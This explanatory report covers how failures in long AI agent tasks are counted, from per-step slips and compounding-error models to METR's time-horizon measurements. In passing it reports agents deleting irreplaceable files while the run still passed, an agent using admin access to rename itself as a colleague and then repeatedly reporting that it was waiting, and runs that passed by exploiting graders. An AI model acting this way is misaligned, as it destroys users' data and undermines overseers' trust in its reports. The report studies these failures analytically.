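# Counting failures in long AI agent tasks: whole tasks, single steps and slips that can be repaired

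## What counts as a failure in a long task

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. While a chatbot answers a question once, an agent fixing a bug opens files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, often for dozens or hundreds of rounds. It commonly makes mistakes along the way. Some do no harm and the agent corrects others, but occasionally one makes the whole task fail hours later. Measuring how good an agent is requires counting its failures, which can mean counting failed tasks, wrong steps, or mistakes that nobody corrected.

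A harness is the software that gives a model tools, keeps its records and controls when it stops. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) splits the harness into three procedures. The first assembles instructions, tool descriptions and some of the history into the text that the model sees. The model replies with an action. The second procedure carries out the action, collects the result and updates the stored state, meaning the files, plan, history and remaining budget. The third checks whether to stop, and if not, the loop starts again. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses of this kind. Because the same model can behave differently in a different harness, the paper defines the agent as the pair of model and harness. A ranking of models by their scores on agent tasks is therefore a ranking of these pairs.

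A run is one attempt at a task, from first step to last. Papers also call it a trajectory, episode or trial. A step is one cycle of the agent's loop, consisting of a thought, an action and the action's result.

### Twelve steps, three slips

Suppose a firm asks an agent to match its March supplier invoices against the bank statement, work out how much the firm still owes, and email a short report to the finance manager. The run takes twelve steps.

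| Step | What the agent does | Slip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the files in the shared folder | |
| 2 | Opens the list of invoices | |
| 3 | Turns the columns of its working copy into numbers, which strips the leading zeros from the suppliers' telephone numbers | Harmless |
| 4 | Opens the March bank statement | |
| 5 | Matches payments to invoices by amount alone, and so confuses two invoices for the same sum | Undone at step 7 |
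| 6 | Compares dates and finds a payment older than the invoice it supposedly settled | |
| 7 | Discards the matches and matches again by invoice number | |
| 8 | Enters a supplier's credit note for €400 as a further debt | Fatal |
| 9 | Adds up what the firm owes | |
| 10 | Writes the report | |
| 11 | Corrects the report's layout | |
| 12 | Emails the report | |

A slip is a single wrong step, whatever its later effect. The telephone numbers don't affect the result, because the report does not use them. The credit note should have lowered the debt by €400 but raised it by that amount, so the manager's total is €800 too high. An automatic check compares that total with the correct figure and marks the run as failed.

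The agent failed its only task, got three of its twelve steps wrong, and left one slip unrepaired. A slip counts as unrepaired here if its damage still affects someone when the run ends. The agent never restored the telephone numbers either, but that slip doesn't count because they were in a working copy that nobody received. The task count alone would make the agent look useless, while the count of unrepaired slips alone would make it look one correction away from a good report.

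The figure of three in twelve depends on where a step begins and ends, and researchers disagree about that. *AgentAtlas* (2026), a proposal for judging agents by more than their final scores, treats one action plus its returned result as a step and numbers the steps from zero, which puts the credit note at step 7. In Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, a common format for logs from different harnesses, the user's request is step 1, so the credit note moves to step 9. One ATIF step can also hold several tool calls, so an agent that opened the invoices and the bank statement together would take one step fewer. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) counts each thought, action and result separately. Counted that way, the same invoice run has 36 steps, and the three wrong actions make up a twelfth of it instead of a quarter.

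*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for counting a step as wrong. The step must commit the agent to something, which merely reading a file does not. It must be wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, not just in hindsight. And it must send the task away from any path that could still solve it. The telephone numbers fail the last condition, so they don't count. The confused matches presumably do, since Rahman and colleagues allow that a later step can offset a mistake. That leaves two wrong steps in twelve. A stricter reader might add steps 9, 10 and 12, in which the agent adds up, writes down and sends a wrong figure. Rahman and colleagues call a mistake of that sort, which results from an earlier mistake, a cascade, and separate it from the root fault that caused it.

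### Why the usual score looks only at the end

Most published tests avoid these disputes by ignoring the steps the agent took. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advises developers to grade what the agent produced, because a test that requires certain tool calls in a certain order marks down valid approaches that its designers did not foresee. It would have been fine, for example, for the invoice agent to write a small program that did all the matching in one step.

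A program can also check how a task ended. Anthropic defines the outcome as the final state of the environment, regardless of what the agent says in its closing message. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the grader looks for the reservation in the database. Averaging the results over many tasks gives developers one number to improve. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) concede in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this is a "clean optimization target".

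A pass or fail result, which Rahman and colleagues call "a single bit", leaves out nearly everything else about the run. A fail also doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake. Anthropic describes a grader that rejected the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…, and recommends reading the records of failed runs to find out whether the agent or the grader was at fault.

In another version of this run, the agent subtracts the credit note at step 8, as it should, and the total comes out right. At step 11, instead of correcting the layout, it tidies the shared folder and deletes the only copy of the March receipt scans. It then emails a correct report, and the run passes because the check covers only the total.

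So the count of failed tasks falls from one to zero, but there are still three wrong steps in twelve and one unrepaired slip. Counting only fatal slips, the ones that cause the task to fail, also gives zero and leaves out the receipts altogether. Rahman and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent ran out of disk space while building a software project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The run was scored as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of a long experiment, and weeks of computation were lost.

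Whether the run with the lost receipts failed depends on how much of the job somebody wrote down. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task by its goal, the conditions that must hold (invariants), the authorised actions and a budget. Task completion requires only that the goal holds at the end. Policy-compliant completion also requires that the agent took no unauthorised action and broke none of the invariants. If "the receipts stay in the folder" is listed as an invariant, the run completes the task but breaks the policy. If nobody listed it, the run counts as policy-compliant too.

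### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers faced this problem long before language models existed, and they have terms for it. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

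In the invoice run with the wrong total, the fault is the decision to enter the credit note as a debt. The error is the wrong entry in the worksheet and, from step 9, the wrong sum. The failure comes only at step 12, when the email goes out. For the four steps before that, the state was wrong but the agent could still have saved the task.

Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never become failures. Redundancy in the system, planned or accidental, may stop an error from spreading. The wrong part of the state may also never be needed, or something may overwrite it before it causes a failure. The last two both happened in the invoice run: no later step needed the telephone numbers, and the second round of matching overwrote the first. Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish detected errors from latent ones, which are present without any signal. The bad matches became a detected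 error at step 6, while the credit note error stayed latent to the end.

The three ways of counting fit this vocabulary fairly well. A failed task is a failure, a wrong step is roughly a fault, and an unrepaired slip is a fault whose error is still there when the run stops. However, Rahman and colleagues use "error" for a wrong step, which an engineer in the older tradition would call a fault, so error rates from two papers may measure different things. The cause of a failure can also lie outside the agent's steps. If the harness had cut the words "credit note" off the page before the model saw it, the entry at step 8 would have been reasonable on the evidence available. The task would then have failed, but neither of the agent's two remaining slips, at steps 3 and 5, would have been the cause.

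The lost receipts also fit this scheme. Avižienis and colleagues note that a service can meet its specification and still be unacceptable to the people who use it. They call this a specification fault, and add that people may recognise the failure only afterwards, from its consequences. Wang, Wen and colleagues apply this point to agents. They treat a malformed tool call as minor if the agent recovers from it, but an unauthorised disclosure of information as a safety failure regardless of the final answer.

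### How long is a long task?

A twelve-step task is short, and the length of longer tasks can be measured in several ways. Wang, Wen and colleagues list cycles of the agent's loop, tool calls, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), clock time, changes to outside systems, and the number of agents and sessions involved. These measures can differ widely. Runs of Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million tokens although each decision is simple. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, instead sets time limits of up to eight hours.

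One reported run shows that the number of steps may have little to do with what went wrong. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting. The agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two changed the outside world, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message. The run therefore has two wrong steps, or 83 if each turn of pointless waiting counts.

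The waiting points to a more general problem with measuring a task's length in steps, because slips also make the run longer. Wang, Wen and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. The invoice agent took twelve steps but would have needed only ten had it matched by invoice number the first time, since steps 6 and 7 only exposed the bad matching and redid it. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed runs of coding agents were longer than successful ones, but such a finding alone can't show whether length caused the failures or problems along the way made the runs longer.

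Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, measure a task's length without reference to any particular agent. Their intrinsic horizon is the smallest number of effective actions an ideal agent would need to finish the task. By their count, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight, however many attempts a real agent makes. An agent that spends fifty actions failing at something simple is still doing a short task. This definition requires someone to work out the shortest route from an expert's demonstration, a solver or a formal specification, which may be hard for open-ended work.

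Human working time is another measure of task length that does not grow when the agent makes mistakes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research organisation METR, explains how METR uses it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. This measures a task's difficulty, not the agent's working time, which is typically several times shorter on tasks the agent completes. METR also requires each task to be a coherent whole, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. The people METR hires are new to the project, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert who knows it. The times presumably also include the workers' own slips and repairs.

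### Which count for which purpose

Different people need these counts for different purposes. Someone comparing two models is probably best served by their pass rates on the same whole tasks, because these don't depend on how each harness divides the work into steps. But two agents with equal pass rates may leave their working environments in very different states.

A developer who wants to improve the agent needs to know which step went wrong, because a fail for the whole task is little help. The choice of step also matters. Under Rahman and colleagues' rule, the first mistake in the invoice run is the bad matching at step 5. The agent corrected that mistake itself, so preventing it would not have saved the report.

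Counting unrepaired slips comes closest to measuring what matters to a firm deciding whether to let an agent into its real folders, provided that someone also weighs the damage. Rabanser and colleagues do this with a safety score, which is one minus the product of the chance that a run breaks a rule and the average severity of the breaches, rated 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a medium breach (0.5) in two runs out of a hundred scores 0.99, and so does one that commits the most severe kind (1) in one run out of a hundred. A firm with irreplaceable receipts may not consider the two agents equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average because, they argue, averaging hides rare disasters.

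Forecasting is the hardest of the four because it concerns tasks longer than any in existing tests. With no passes and fails to count, a forecaster has to extrapolate. One method is to track the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which agents succeed at a stated rate such as 50%. Another is to estimate the chance that a single step goes right and raise it to the power of the number of steps in the longer task. This second method treats every slip as fatal, but two of the three slips in the invoice run were not.

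## The arithmetic of accumulating slips

If each of N steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all N succeed with probability p^N. At 99% per step, an agent gets through 10 steps without a slip 90% of the time, 70 steps about half the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. The runs that Rahman and colleagues collected averaged 28 steps on SWE-bench (bugs from real software projects) and 33 on TerminalBench (jobs on a command line), and the longest reached 200. According to a newsletter from TinyFish, an agent vendor, everybody who estimates what an agent will do in practice uses this formula, and the newsletter's writer has never seen anyone persuaded to stop using it.

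### LeCun's argument

The best-known use of the formula is Yann LeCun's argument that language models can't produce long correct answers. LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who was then also at Meta, made it in March 2023 at the debate *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* These models are autoregressive, which means they write one token at a time and feed each token back in before choosing the next. LeCun pictures all possible texts as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Each new token has some chance e of leaving the smaller tree, so an answer of n tokens is correct with chance (1 − e)^n.

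In a thread posted after the debate and preserved on the note-sharing site Scrapbox, LeCun accepted that training can make e smaller but denied that it can remove the exponential fall in the chance of a correct answer. In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated the claim in September 2025. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance halves about every 70 tokens if e is 1%, and about every 700 if e is 0.1%. Cutting the error rate in half therefore only doubles the length of output that a model can produce with the same chance of being correct.

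The algebra is correct, but it describes a real system only if the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is ever corrected. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

If steps are independent, clean runs are always rarer when the slip rate varies between steps than when every step has the average rate. For example, suppose a task has 100 steps, of which 99 never go wrong and one goes wrong half the time. The average slip rate is 0.5%. If every step had that rate, 61% of runs would be clean (0.995^100), but only 50% are.

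Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reach a more hopeful result from unequal error rates, but only because they also reduce the expected number of errors. They separate a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, from the rest, and assume that the error rate of the rest approaches zero as the context grows. The chance that a text of n tokens is correct is then (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k), where k is the number of key tokens and e_key and e_non are the error rates of key and other tokens. They put k at roughly 9% of natural text. If the 90 key tokens in a text of 1,000 fail at a rate of 1% and the others practically never do, the text is correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token fails at a rate of 1%.

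How the chance falls with length then depends on how k grows. If k grows with the logarithm of n, the chance falls as a power law. If k stops growing at some maximum, the chance stops falling. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. They also leave the link from tokens to an agent's steps for later work, so we can't get a figure for agents from their model.

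For agents, the assumption about repair matters most. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) rules out repair with the axiom that adding more tokens never brings a text closer to the right one. It suggests that for code, this distance could be measured by counting failed tests. Under this axiom, an agent could never turn a failing test into a passing one with a later edit, yet that is a large part of what coding agents do. The invoice agent also broke the axiom when it threw away its bad matches at step 7.

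Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whom Arbuzov and colleagues cite, made a similar objection in the discussion under *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*. A model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer. Another commenter thought this didn't address a separate worry, that a model trained on human text moves away from anything it saw in training as it adds its own text, and may not know how to behave.

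### What imitation learning had already worked out

That second worry is older than large language models. In imitation learning, a program (the learner) trains on recordings of an expert and tries to choose the same actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed what can happen when the learner acts on its own. Suppose it picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert gets into, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the learner's expected total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

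*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the square to the learner's failure to get back on track. With chance ε the learner slips at step 1, enters a situation that the recordings never covered, and gets all T steps wrong. With chance ε(1 − ε) it first slips at step 2 and gets T − 1 steps wrong, and so on. For ε = 0.5%, the expected total is about 22 wrong steps in a run of 100 and about 74 in a run of 200. A learner that got straight back on track after each slip would average half a wrong step in the shorter run and one in the longer.

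The square in this result comes from the amount of bad work after the first slip, not from how often runs fail. The chance that the learner slips at all is the same as before, and 61% of its 100-step runs are still clean. The square therefore matters to someone who pays for every wrong invoice, but it would not show up in a pass-or-fail check of each run.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a training method, DAgger, that can bring the growth back to linear. The learner acts, the expert marks what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again on all the data collected so far. After several rounds, the learner has seen its own typical mistakes and how to recover from them. They tested the method on a racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition.

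Their bound on the extra cost is u × T × ε, plus a constant, where ε is the error rate in the situations that the learner itself gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is, and the bound grows linearly with T. But u can be as large as T, and then the bound grows with the square of T. In the invoice runs, any competent clerk could redo the bad matching, but nobody could bring back the only copy of the March receipts, so training in recovery would not reduce the damage from deleting it.

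In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that even when a learner only sees recordings of the expert, its gap to the expert can grow linearly with task length instead of with the square. The proof assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner uses one policy for all steps, and the training score is the logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the expert's action. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with total reward scaled to the same range at every length, the gap didn't widen as the task got longer. Their results on text generation were less clear. If the expert acts partly at random, the gap can still grow with the square unless something like recoverability holds.

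### An agent that slips more and succeeds more

Two invented agents illustrate how repair affects task success. Agent A slips on 0.5% of its steps and never repairs a slip. Agent B slips on 4% of its steps, eight times as often, but repairs 95% of its slips. The example assumes for now that slips are independent, that any unrepaired slip is fatal, and that repairs take no extra steps.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
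|---|---|---|
| Step accuracy | 99.5% | 96% |
| Clean runs over 100 steps | 61% | 2% |
| Task success over 100 steps | 61% | 82% |
| Task success over 1,000 steps | 0.7% | 13.5% |

Only 5% of B's slips are fatal, so B makes a fatal slip on 0.2% of its steps (4% × 5%) and succeeds on 82% of 100-step tasks (0.998^100). A slips on 0.5% of its steps, and all of its slips are fatal. B therefore succeeds about a third more often than A at 100 steps and twenty times as often at 1,000. The two agents would succeed equally often if B repaired only 87.5% of its slips, because the unrepaired eighth of its 4% slip rate would equal A's 0.5%.

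In practice, repairs take steps. Suppose each repair takes B two extra steps, as fixing the bad matching took the invoice agent, and that B can also slip on those steps. A task of 100 useful steps then takes B about 108 steps, and B's success rate drops by only one or two percentage points. If a harness sets a tight limit on steps, the drop could be larger.

The accuracy figures also depend on how the harness divides a run into steps. If it logged ten of A's actions as one step, A's accuracy would fall from 99.5% to 95.1% with no change in its behaviour. Comparing that 95.1% with B's 96% from a harness that logs every action would be misleading, because A would rank below B only as a result of the different logging. Larger steps can also reverse the ranking when both agents are logged the same way. If B completes each repair within the same block of ten actions, and a grader looks only at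 the state at the end of the block, B gets 98% of its blocks right against A's 95.1%.

### Sound, contaminated, failed

The table treats the outcome of each slip as decided immediately, but in the invoice run the credit note sat in the worksheet for four steps before the email went out. A model with three states allows for this delay. A run is sound while it contains no error that could still do harm. It becomes contaminated when a slip leaves such an error behind, and it fails when the harm can no longer be repaired. At each step, a sound run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes sound again with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

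The share of contaminations that end in failure matters most. A contaminated run fails at the next step with chance b, one step later with chance (1 − r − b) × b, and so on, so the share is the sum of these chances, b/(r + b). If slips are rare, the run is sound nearly all the time, and its failure rate per step is about q × b/(r + b). The exact average number of steps before failure is (q + r + b)/(q × b).

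Many pairs of r and b give Agent B's repair rate, which requires only that b/(r + b) be 5%. With r at 95% and b at 5%, each slip is settled at the next step. With r at 19% and b at 1%, this takes five steps on average. In this slower version, 85% of runs have not failed after 100 steps, but 14% of all runs are still contaminated, which leaves only 71% sound. If the task ends with a delivery, as the invoice task did, the contaminated runs immediately become failures. B's success rate is then 71% instead of 82%, although its odds of repairing a slip are the same. An agent that finds its mistakes slowly is therefore at a disadvantage in the last steps of a task, so a final check before delivery makes some sense.

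Miranda suggests a chain with two states, on course and off course, as an alternative to LeCun's formula. If a run can always get back on course, the chance of being on course eventually levels off, at 83% if each step has a 4% chance of leaving the course and a 19% chance of returning. If there is also a 1% chance of irreversible failure, only 16% of runs are on course after 1,000 steps. Repair slows the exponential decay, but removes it only if no mistake is ever final. Miranda proposes testing which curve is right by fitting both to success rates at different run lengths, for models that work with a strict checker such as the one in Lean, a language for formal proofs.

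Estimating r and b for a real agent requires records of successful runs as well as failed ones. Wang, Wen and colleagues annotated 95 failed runs, and no response in them ever removed the damage. This doesn't show that r is zero, because runs in which the agent repaired everything mostly succeeded and so were left out of the sample.

### Slips that come in bunches

The remaining assumption is that slips are independent. Without it, the chance of a run with no slips is usually higher. Suppose an agent slips on 5% of its steps. If the slips are independent, it gets through 20 steps without one 36% of the time (0.95^20).

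Now suppose that each slip has a 50% chance of being followed immediately by another, while the average slip rate stays at 5%. Half of all slips then follow another slip, so the other half follow good steps, and the agent slips after a good step only 2.6% of the time. If we treat the first step as if it followed a good one, a 20-step run has no slips with probability 0.974^20, or about 59%. (Giving the first step the full 5% lowers this to 57%.) The agent still makes about one slip per 20 steps, but the slips come in bunches, so more runs have none.

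The average slip rate alone doesn't determine how many runs will be clean. If every run of 20 steps had exactly one slip, no run would be clean. If one run in twenty consisted entirely of slips and the others had none, 95% would be clean. Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, call dependence positive when errors make further errors more likely and successes make further successes more likely. They call it negative when the reverse is true, as when a worker becomes more careful after a mistake. Positive dependence raises the chance of a clean run above p^N, and negative dependence lowers it below p^N.

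Differences between tasks have the same effect as bunching. If an agent never slips on half of its tasks and slips on 10% of steps in the other half, its average slip rate per step is again 5%, but 56% of its 20-step runs have no slips. The runs that survive longest are mostly on easy tasks, so the hazard rate (the chance of failing in the next stretch, given no failure so far) falls as runs get longer, even though the agent isn't improving.

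### Do correlated errors make long tasks fail faster?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, expect long tasks to fail faster than independent errors would predict. They reason that a confused agent tends to stay confused, so errors are positively correlated, which raises the variance of the results and leads to "super-linear degradation". They are right about the variance, at least for the number of slips, which in the 20-step example is 0.95 for independent slips and about 2.5 for bunched ones. But the extra variance comes from a few very bad runs and more clean ones, so it is no reason to expect more failures.

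TinyFish similarly reports, from a synthesis of 27 papers, that agents seldom catch an early mistake, so the chance of finishing a long run without errors falls faster than a constant success rate per step (p^N) would predict. That can't be the whole explanation, because p^N already assumes that agents never catch a mistake. TinyFish warns that correlated failure is a proposed mechanism that nobody has measured.

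Let p be the chance that an agent gets the next step right when it has made no slips so far. If p stays the same throughout, the chance of a clean run, meaning N steps without a slip, is exactly p^N. The agent's behavior after a slip doesn't affect this figure, because the run is already no longer clean. Clean runs normally succeed, and some runs with slips do too, so the task success rate is at least p^N unless clean runs fail for outside reasons such as a faulty grader.

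Success falls below p^N only if a sound agent's slip rate rises during the run. Later steps may be harder, or a long history may make the agent worse at choosing its next action. If the rate climbs steadily from 0.5% at the first step to 1.5% at the hundredth, only 37% of runs are clean, while a forecaster who measured 0.5% on short tasks would predict 61%. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for such gaps, the horizon residual. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the success predicted from matched short stages and the actual success on the full task, which is about 0.5 in this example. The paper stresses that the residual shows the size of the mismatch but not its cause, since harder decisions and a cluttered history could both produce it.

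A drop in the repair rate can make a forecast that counted on repairs too high, but it can't push success below p^N. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), a test that builds long tasks out of separate skills, the share of failed goals that agents recovered within three further attempts fell from 84% to 70% as the workload grew about sixteenfold. If agent B's repair rate dropped by the same amount, from 95% to about 80%, its fatal slips would rise from 0.2% to 0.8% of steps. Its success over 100 steps would fall from 82% to 45%, which is below agent A's 61% but still far above the 2% of runs in which B makes no slips.

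### How nuclear engineers handled dependent errors

Nuclear safety analysts were estimating the probability of dependent mistakes decades earlier. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980 draft, final version 1983) set out THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. An analyst breaks a job into small actions and gives each one a probability of error. If an error can be corrected, the analyst multiplies its probability by the chance that the correction fails. For example, if an operator leaves a valve in the wrong position 1% of the time, and a colleague who checks against a written list misses this 10% of the time, the valve stays wrong 0.1% of the time. This is the same calculation as agent B's 4% × 5%.

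Multiplying the two failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and they may well not be. For example, the colleague may trust the operator or have misread the same instruction. THERP therefore has five levels of dependence. Each has a formula that uses N, a person's chance of failing at a task in isolation, to give their chance of failing at it after a failure at the previous task. The handbook documents no data behind these formulas and recommends revising them as data arrive, so they are best read as structured guesses. The table applies them to agent B, with N as the 5% chance that B fails to repair a slip.

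| Dependence | Chance of failing again | With N = 5% | B's task success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 5% | 82% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 9.8% | 68% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 18.6% | 47% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 52.5% | 12% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 2% |

High dependence, at 52.5%, is close to the bunched slips above, where a slip led to another half the time. There the bunching raised the share of clean runs from 36% to 59%, but here it cuts task success from 82% to 12%. When failures fall together, clean runs become more common because they need every step to go right, and fatal slips also become more common because each requires both a slip and a missed repair. The usual intuition that correlated errors are dangerous comes from cases like this one, in which one safeguard backs up another.

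If B's 95% was measured on its own slips during real runs, the figure already includes the effect of the dependence. The table matters when the figure comes from a separate test, such as one in which B had to find mistakes that researchers had planted in someone else's work. An agent may do well on such a test and still miss a slip caused by its own misreading. The invoice agent added up its worksheet correctly at step 9, but repeating the sum would not have revealed the credit note, because the wrong entry was in the worksheet. Comparing the total with the supplier's statement of account would have been a more independent check.

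## Tests that score the whole task by its length

The best-known measurements of agents on long tasks come from METR, which runs each agent on a couple of hundred tasks of different lengths. It marks each run as a pass or a fail and reports the length at which the agent should succeed half the time. These measurements don't include slip rates or repair rates. Other researchers have since tried to use these results to estimate the rate at which agents go wrong, but their estimates depend heavily on the curve they fit to the data.

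### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first bases each task's length on how long it took the people who finished it. If nobody finished a task, a researcher estimates its length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, with lengths from one second to more than 20 hours. Most of them involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

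The agent then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, within a limit on tokens and time. A program scores each run as a pass or a fail. Some runs pass because the agent exploited a weakness in the scoring program. To catch these, METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people review the flagged runs before the scores become final. The calculation uses only the final pass or fail from each run, so repaired slips and deleted receipts make no difference.

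Next, METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, and METR estimates h and β separately for each agent. Plotted against the logarithm of t, the formula gives an S-shaped logistic curve, close to 100% for very short tasks and close to zero for very long ones. (Plotted against t itself, the curve is called log-logistic.) Tasks from large families get less weight, so a family of sixteen similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

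When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The chance is 80% at a length of h × (1/4)^(1/β), so the ratio between the two horizons depends only on β. For an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes if β is 1 and about six minutes if β is 0.6.

### A trend that depends on the tasks

Thomas Kwa and others at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They tested models released since 2019 on 170 tasks and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. The 80% horizon followed a similar trend but was roughly five times shorter.

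In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and raised the number that would take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This changed the horizons of existing agents. The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of the older GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because the older models moved down and the newer ones up, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which would explain part of the apparent speedup.

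Agents soon reached the limits of this suite too. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. By May, METR was warning on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

An update followed on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as far longer than the original tasks and often more open-ended. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments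 and did worse than people.

On open-ended tasks like the first, a person judges the result instead of an automatic check. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. The rapid trend therefore applies mainly to tasks whose results can be checked automatically, which are also the easiest for developers to train their models on.

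### How far apart 50% and 80% lie

The gap between the two horizons can be large. The philosopher Toby Ord compares them for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). tdo (2025) gives GPT-5's figures on the original suite in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from METR's analysis of its own modelling assumptions, and the 80% horizon is calculated from a percentage change given there.

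| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10 |

Someone who wants an 80% success rate should therefore give Opus 4.6 jobs of about one hour, not twelve. The choice of threshold can also change which model looks best. Before GPT-5, Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes, ahead of o3 at 1 hour 32 minutes. But according to tdo, o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the longest 80% horizon, at 20 minutes.

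The differences between models are often smaller than the uncertainty in each model's result. METR estimates this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and runs from its data and refitting the curve. It gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that METR needs some tasks an agent can do and some it can't, and that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, which left little to limit the estimate from above.

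A few tasks can change the measured horizon a great deal. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions are public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of its advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench, which contributes only five tasks to the suite. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply very good at optimisation problems of this kind.

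Because of the shape of the logistic curve, an agent's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. METR edited the record of Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A logistic curve doesn't easily fit an agent that occasionally fails a very easy task. In the real record, those failures flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

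For the same reason, the curve is also unreliable for finding a 99% horizon. By the formula above, Opus 4.6 would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 20 seconds. METR does not report horizons at 99%, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### A half-life for agents

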